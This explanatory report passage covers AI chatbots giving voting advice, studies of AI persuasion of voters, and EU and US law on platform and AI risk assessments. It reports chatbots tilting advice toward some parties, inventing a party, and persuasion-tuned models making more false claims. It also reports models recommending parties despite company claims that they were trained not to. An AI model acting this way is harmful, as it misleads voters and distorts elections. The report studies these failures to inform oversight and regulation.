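Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of the voters. For a slim majority, it named a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and its advice would have left voters worse off in only a little over 10% of cases. The gains were largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who rarely use traditional voting aids. These results are an argument against the AP's demand that chatbots refuse to give voting advice.

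But the errors favored some parties over others. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW. The BSW combines left-wing economics with strict views on immigration, much like Party Q, so the shortcut in the example may explain part of the pattern. Atkinson and Saproza think the true causes are extremely difficult to trace.

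The two tests are consistent with each other. The Dutch one spread its profiles over every party in parliament, so neglect of small parties counted heavily. The German one used the actual electorate, most of which supports larger parties, and covered only three issues. An assessor would need to report both the AP's 56%, which shows the problem it found, and the 70%, which shows that many people might still get better advice than they have now. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) sided with the AP after finding that chatbots favoured certain Danish parties.

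### When the evidence runs out

Part of the problem is what a chatbot does when it doesn't know a party's position. To test this, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash) official party statements from StemWijzer and its German equivalent, Wahl-O-Mat, and asked what each party thought. Three smaller models then graded the answers for accuracy, neutral wording and suitable caution.

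When given a clear statement, the models scored 97% on the German questions. The score fell to 86% when the researchers removed the statement, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a contradictory one. The results also shifted with the party's name and the language of the answer, which suggests that the models filled gaps with their existing associations with each party. They also tended to soften harsh rhetoric, which is a distortion if voters ought to know about the harshness.

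So a chatbot that works from party manifestos should do better than one answering from its training data. Wahl.chat, built for the 2025 German election, works this way and tells users when a party has not addressed a question. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments in which a similar bot, based on official party documents, improved young adults' knowledge of party positions without changing how they rated the parties.

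### Chatbots told to persuade

The AP emphasised that the chatbots' bias was not deliberate, according to The Jakarta Post (2025). A separate danger is that somebody instructs a chatbot to persuade people. Two large studies of this danger appeared in December 2025.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a Nature paper by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports experiments run before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The researchers randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of campaign advertisements in earlier elections. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland,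 opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

The models persuaded mostly with facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. Some of their claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in Science, examined what makes a model persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference, which is surprising given a decade of worry about Cambridge Analytica.

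The researchers also checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. They estimated that a model with every advantage would shift opinion by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The likely reason is that persuasion depends on giving a lot of information, and a model that has to produce many claims soon starts to run out of true ones. This does not mean that the false claims made the models more persuasive.

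Both studies paid people for their attention, whereas an actual campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. The effects also faded, with roughly two fifths of the shift in Hackenburg's study remaining after a month. Even so, the effects are far larger than those of the feed experiments.

An assessor needs different tests for biased advice and persuasion. Biased advice appears in the model's answers, so testing it with a few thousand invented voter profiles is enough. Persuasion is a change in people, so measuring it takes participants and a control group. A chatbot could pass one test and fail the other if, for example, it describes every party's programme correctly and then argues persuasively for the party that deployed it.

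### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act lists AI systems "intended to be used for influencing" an election result or people's voting behaviour among its high-risk uses. It exempts tools that voters never encounter, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. A system's intended use depends largely on the purpose its maker states, so a bot that a party builds to win votes is clearly covered. OpenAI and Google can argue that they built a general assistant, and the more firmly their terms discourage voting advice, the stronger that argument becomes. The AP thinks AI systems that give voting advice should meet the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy and consistency. That is a sensible policy, but the Act probably doesn't classify general chatbots as high-risk.

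Someone who turns a general model into a voting aid is in a different position, because the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider. The creator of keus.nl might have had to document the system, test its accuracy and manage its risks before launch. He could have argued that he wanted to inform voters, not influence them.

Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, the closest thing in the Act to a DPIA. Before using a high-risk system, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, the likely harms, the human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. It must then notify the national supervisor of the results. The duty applies to only some deployers (organisations that use a system in their work): public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users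 of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

| Situation | High-risk under the AI Act? | Article 27 assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| A municipality offers residents an AI voting aid | Probably | Yes, if high-risk |
| A party runs a bot that argues for its candidate | Yes | Normally no |
| A start-up launches an AI voting aid | Arguable | Normally no |
| A voter asks ChatGPT which party to choose | Probably not | No |

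The assessment thus covers municipalities but not parties, even though parties have more reason to tilt an election. The duties do not yet apply even to those covered. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026), a news item for Dutch local authorities.

The Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and these already apply. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that the accompanying code of practice names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation could cover a model that someone uses to sway voters, but it fits the AP's findings poorly because they involved no manipulation. Hacker and colleagues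 also object that the Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, although older ones can do similar damage. For example, a less capable model could also have invented a party, as Keus.nl did.

They think the DSA defines systemic risk better, because its definition takes account of a service's reach and mentions elections. The DSA already covers chatbots inside designated platforms, which allowed the Commission to investigate Grok on X. A stand-alone chatbot is covered only once the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well above the designation threshold of 45 million. Yet regulators' 2026 report, which reviewed the assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, does not appear to include any stand-alone chatbot. The Commission's draft election guidelines, which include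 advice on generative AI, are also addressed to designated services.

The remaining option is the GDPR, which nobody seems to have tried here. A person who tells a chatbot their views on immigration to get voting advice is disclosing political opinions, so the company probably needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). But it could complete one without checking which party the chatbot recommends.

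### The companies' own tests

Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT not to "recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. Microsoft's Copilot did decline to give voting advice in a Dutch media test reported by IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, while ChatGPT suggested D66.

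OpenAI and Anthropic have also published tests of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with varying political slants, and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Outsiders cannot check that figure because it comes from users' private conversations.

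A month later Anthropic released a test built from 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same task from opposing political positions, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. A model scores well if it puts equal effort into both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%. Anthropic published the requests and the grading instructions, so anyone can rerun or criticize the test. As in OpenAI's test, a language model does the grading. Both tests concentrate on American politics.

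Neither would have caught what the AP found. The Dutch chatbots sent 30% of profiles to a party on the right and 25% to one on the left, which looks fairly balanced in a test that compares two sides. The parties that lost out were centrist, small or local. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle that a model's measured political bias depends on the instrument.

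Peters and colleagues note that the DSA and the AI Act both call for assessments of AI that affects elections, yet no standard audit exists. They have published the code for their own test, and voting aids in several countries publish their questions and party positions, so a journalist could repeat most of the AP's work in a week. The companies' logs show how many voters ask a chatbot for advice and what answers they receive, but no law yet clearly requires the companies to count these requests.

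## California's children's design code and the free speech objection

A US law requiring companies to count such requests, or to report how their feeds affect an election, would have to survive the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Facebook's US privacy reviews avoid this problem because the company agreed to them in a settlement. In 2022 California passed a law requiring assessments to protect children, but the courts blocked that requirement before it took effect.

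### What the code required

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which drew on a British code. It applies to businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a business had to write a "data protection impact assessment", a term taken from the GDPR. The assessment had to address eight questions, which went well beyond data. Four were about whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, contacts or conduct. The others covered harm from algorithms, harm from targeted advertising, features that prolong use, and the collection of sensitive data.

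The business then had to draw up a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks before any child used the feature. California's attorney general could request the assessments, which stayed confidential, and could seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. By requiring businesses to assess risks and act on them before launch, the code went further than the DSA does for most features.

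### How the appeals court reasoned

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and X, sued in December 2022, and a district judge blocked the whole law in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept the block on the assessments and lifted most of the rest (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2024).

The state argued that the assessment was a minor part of a law about data, that only the government would read it, and that the duty to reduce risks did not mention content. The judges rejected all three arguments. They said that the provision's main effect was to make companies write down opinions, and that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government reads them. They also said that companies had to reduce the risks listed in the eight questions, most of which concerned content.

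The state's own example supported the free speech objection. In it, a student researches eating disorders for a school project, and the software then shows her more posts on the subject. To judge whether that is a risk, the company has to decide which posts about eating disorders harm children, and to reduce the risk, it has to show fewer of those posts. The court concluded that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State".

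The next issue was how strictly to judge the law. American courts are lenient when a state makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, such as the terms of a lawyer's fee. They are stricter about other rules on commercial speech, and strictest about rules that compel opinions on controversial subjects or restrict speech because of its content. Few laws pass this strictest test, called strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling aim and that no less restrictive method would achieve it.

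The court applied strict scrutiny and thought the assessment would probably fail. It was willing to assume that protecting children from unwanted material on self-harm was a compelling aim, but said California could instead have encouraged voluntary filters, educated parents or enforced its existing criminal laws. The judges also repeated a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that material likely to distress a child includes news about war and school shootings, as well as teenagers' own political and religious posts.

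Governments often require companies to assess risks, and few people think a chemical plant's accident report raises a free speech issue. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that making businesses measure and disclose some kinds of risk "might not create a problem", but objected that the risk here consisted of children seeing disfavoured speech. A footnote left open whether a narrower report on features that prolong use, or on sensitive data, would be lawful. The court counted five of the eight questions in the required assessment as being about content and two as being about design or data. It put the question of whether algorithms could harm children in neither group, although that question is the closest to feed ranking.

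### The rulings since 2024

The case went back to the district judge in the Northern District of California, who blocked the entire law again in March 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), she reasoned that a company can tell whether the law covers it only by examining whether its content appeals to children.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed a year later in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of one use of it, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its lawful ones. The court noted that the law can cover a company simply because many of its users are children. The state had named Lyft, Ticketmaster and Peloton as possible examples, and NetChoice offered no real rebuttal. The assessment requirement had failed this test in 2024 because it raised the same speech problem every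 time a company completed an assessment.

The Ninth Circuit kept the block on the code's limits on data use and manipulative design, but on the ground that they were too vague. The limits depended on what was "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and companies could not tell whether that included lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings.

The 2026 appeal did not concern the block on the assessment, which stayed in force. *April 3 Update* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that most of the other rules took effect that day, including those on estimating users' ages and on privacy settings. Ariel Fox Johnson, a lawyer who had filed a brief supporting the code, was encouraged, noting in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court had now twice thrown out most of the lower court's order.

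California then dropped the assessment requirement. The California Assembly's *AB 2246* (2026), an analysis of the bill as of April, explains that the bill copies the old code but leaves out the parts the court had rejected, including the impact assessment. The governor signed the bill on 10 September, and it replaces the old code on 1 January 2027, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Orrick. Frankfurt Kurnit, another firm, confirms that the signed version has no impact assessments. The courts found only that the original requirement would probably fail, and they may now never have to reach a final judgment on it.

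### X Corp. v. Bonta

Another 2022 California law dealt more directly with elections. It required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, with figures on the posts they had flagged and acted on. The state would publish the reports. Companies did not have to remove anything, and could say that they had no policy on a subject.

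X sued, but a district judge treated the reports as ordinary factual disclosure and declined to block the law. In September 2024, less than three weeks after ruling on the children's code, the same three appeals judges reversed that decision in X Corp. v. Bonta. They reasoned that a company explaining what it counts as disinformation is taking a position on a political controversy, so strict scrutiny applied and the law probably failed it. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements.

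The children's code was easy to describe as censorship because it required companies to act on their opinions. The reporting law required only a description, and it still failed. Most Europeans would find Canada's register of government software or the public reports under the DSA mild, but an American state could not safely copy the election chapters of the DSA reports.

### Whether a ranking is speech

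The First Amendment could protect a report, a feed or both. The leading case on feeds is Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing conservative posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it uses its own standards to decide what a feed like Facebook's includes, demotes or leaves out. Texas could not override those choices to promote "its own vision of ideological balance".

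The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards. That omission could matter a great deal, since most ranking formulas that have caused political trouble mainly predict what people will do.

California's law against "addictive feeds", which bars platforms from giving minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent, has tested the exception. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit mostly refused to block the law in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). Meta, TikTok and YouTube then tried again to block it, and Judge Edward Davila turned them down on 5 August 2026. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). He reasoned that when a platform promotes cat videos, it is not because its directors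 admire cats, whereas a ban on self-harm posts is a value judgement and therefore expressive.

Facebook's 2018 ranking would be hard to sort this way. The points it gave for predicted comments look like Davila's mirror, but Facebook's decision to show less from publishers and to call comments more "meaningful" than likes looks like a judgement about what a good feed is.

Under this distinction, a company would also have a much stronger First Amendment defence for favouring a party deliberately than for running software that did so by accident. Deliberate favouritism would express a political opinion, which the amendment protects most strongly. So Jonathan Zittrain's digital gerrymandering is probably harder to forbid than the side effect that the Polish and Spanish parties complained about.

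Platforms that claim their feeds are speech risk losing immunity from lawsuits over what those feeds recommend. In August 2024 another federal appeals court relied on Moody to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so TikTok could not use the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts. The mother of a ten-year-old who had died attempting a "blackout challenge" could therefore sue.

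Even if every court adopted Davila's view, it would help defend only laws that regulate the feed itself. A company required to write about whether its feed harmed an election could still argue that the state was compelling it to express an opinion.

### Why elections are a harder case than children

If a state copied the DSA and required large platforms to assess "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" before launching a feature, and to reduce those effects, the law would face every argument that defeated the children's code and several more.

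Courts have long accepted that a state may protect children from some material that adults have a right to see, but this did not save the code. No similar allowance exists for adults reading about politics. The aim of a law requiring assessments of democratic harms would also be in doubt. Judges would probably find that a state has a compelling interest in voters getting accurate information about where and when to vote. But if the harm is that a feed gives Party A more reach than Party B, the remedy is to even out the reach, and Moody rejected ideological balance as a reason to interfere.

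Vagueness would also be a problem. If companies cannot tell what is materially detrimental to a child, they will struggle to say what is negative for civic discourse. Readers of the attack post in the 2018 example would disagree over whether it showed a decline in public manners or held a politician to account.

It also matters who reads the assessments. California, like most states, elects its attorney general, so the official demanding a report on political speech could be on the ballot. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about New York's insurance regulator and the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. A confidential report on how a platform treats politicians would give an official leverage for that kind of coercion.

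A facial challenge to a duty to assess election effects would also be easier to win. NetChoice had difficulty with the examples of Lyft and Peloton, but this duty would involve political speech every time a company complied.

Recent rulings on narrower laws give little reason for optimism. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election deepfakes, one for violating the First Amendment and the other for conflicting with the federal law that shields websites from liability.

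### Assessments of data handling

Most American assessment laws avoid the free speech objection by covering only personal data. Since 2023, Virginia has required companies to assess targeted advertising, the sale of personal data, the use of sensitive data and some risky kinds of profiling. Other states have similar rules. Companies normally give these assessments to the attorney general on request, not to the public.

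California has its own risk assessment rules, which cover adults and children alike. They are part of expanded regulations under the state's Consumer Privacy Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). A company must weigh the risks to privacy against the benefits before it sells personal data, processes sensitive data or lets software make significant decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan, a job or a home. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess practices that were already under way when the rules took effect, and start sending the privacy agency basic details in 2028.

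Commentators disagreed from the start about whether the 2024 ruling threatens rules like these. That August, a law firm's privacy team asked on Privacy World (2024) whether ordinary data assessments were now at risk. Eric Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that the ruling would help to invalidate many attempts to regulate the internet and AI, and called compulsory assessments a "pro-censorship regulatory tool". The ACLU of Northern California also welcomed the decision, but stressed in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* that privacy rules unrelated to content often do not violate the constitution. In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), EPIC, a privacy group that had defended the code, likewise attributed the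 outcome to the part about harmful content.

The ACLU's reading fits the opinion better, since the Ninth Circuit said it was not threatening other assessment schemes. But that reassurance is limited, because the judges contrasted the children's code with a California rule that makes companies count privacy requests, such as how many people asked them to delete data. The risk assessments in force since 2026 go further, requiring a company to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. That judgment concerns the company's own conduct and not other people's speech, which is probably enough for the requirement to survive a free speech challenge.

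None of these rules would reveal much about elections. California's list of sensitive data includes religious and philosophical beliefs and trade union membership but, unlike the GDPR's, not political opinions. A platform that guessed its users' party to rank their feeds might therefore not have to assess that use, unless it also sold the data. The rules on software decisions cover loans and jobs, not feeds.

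Bills in Congress have the same gap. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats first introduced in 2019, would have the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess their automated systems. The first version listed political opinions among the personal data that would make a system high-risk. The 2022, 2023 and 2025 versions focus instead on "critical decisions" in fields such as housing, employment and health care. That focus makes them easier to defend in court, but they would not cover the hypothetical ranking change, with its 40-point difference between the parties. Congress has not passed any version.

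### The argument about Europe

American politicians have made much the same objection to the DSA, although the First Amendment does not bind the European Union. Their argument is worth considering, partly because American judges found a version of it convincing.

Critics say the EU's Digital Services Act lets officials restrict speech indirectly in ways they could not openly order. Platforms must assess harms that include the effects of lawful posts and report to the European Commission, which can fine them if their measures fall short. Critics argue that a cautious company will remove or bury more than the law requires, and that this also affects Americans because most platforms have one set of rules for the whole world. The Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee made this argument in a July 2025 report. The report's most quoted example was an exercise at a Commission workshop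 for platforms that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In a February 2025 speech in Munich, Vice President JD Vance had attacked the cancellation of Romania's election.

The critics' best piece of evidence is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded Musk of his duty to limit harmful content and mentioned the open proceedings against X. The Commission said it had not approved the timing or wording, and Breton left the following month. In December 2025 the American government barred him and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country.

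Defenders answer that the Act regulates procedures and design. It does not define which speech is illegal, and it forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users' posts. Platforms must assess risks to freedom of expression, and when they remove a post, they must give the user reasons and a way to appeal. US federal law gives Americans no such right. None of the DSA fines so far has concerned political posts. The workshop exercise was not an order, and a Romanian court annulled the election under Romanian law.

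The lack of an order gives defenders only limited support. Facebook dropped its election reminder in Ireland, and TikTok withdrew its voucher scheme, before any regulator had made a binding decision. Regulators could presumably get a platform to change its policy on political posts in the same way, and few outsiders would know. The Commission, which decides on the fines, also recommends in its election guidelines that platforms make disinformation, much of which is lawful, less prominent.

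The critics are right about one kind of assessment, in which a company has to identify harmful lawful speech and show the regulator that it has reduced it. Their argument is weak when they extend it to the whole Act. A company can produce a table of how widely its feed distributed each party's posts without anyone deciding whether a post is true or hateful. People who suspect platforms of suppressing conservatives ought to want that table too. Texas's 2021 law, a Republican measure, required platforms to publish figures twice a year on the posts they removed, and the Supreme Court did not rule on that part.

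### Which assessments could survive in the United States

| What the law requires | Example | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which lawful content is harmful, and reduce it | California's 2022 children's code | Fails |
| Explain policies on disinformation and similar subjects | The law in X Corp. v. Bonta | Fails |
| Assess the handling of personal data | California's 2026 rules | Probably survives |
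| Assess features that prolong use, whatever the content | None tested | Open |
| Publish each candidate's reach against a fixed baseline | None | Uncertain |
| Assess the government's own software | Canada's questionnaire, if a state copied it | Survives |

The last row is safe because a government can tell its own departments what to write. The fifth row is the one that matters for feeds. Its best defence would be that the figures are factual. The law could take the list of candidates from the electoral register and prescribe the chronological feed as the baseline, without asking the company to judge whether the result was good or bad. Huszár and colleagues published such figures without expressing a view on any politician.

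A court might still find the subject too controversial for the lenient test, and by prescribing a baseline the state would take a side in an argument researchers have not settled. A federal appeals court also set an unfavourable precedent in 2019, when it blocked a Maryland law requiring newspapers' websites, among others, to publish who had bought political advertisements and for how much, even though that information was more plainly factual than an amplification rate. But the newspapers had a stronger claim than a social network would, because they had done nothing to cause the foreign interference that worried Maryland.

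Such a law could require only the figure. If the legislature also required platforms to close the gap between the parties, it would be demanding the ideological balance that the Supreme Court refused to let Texas impose.
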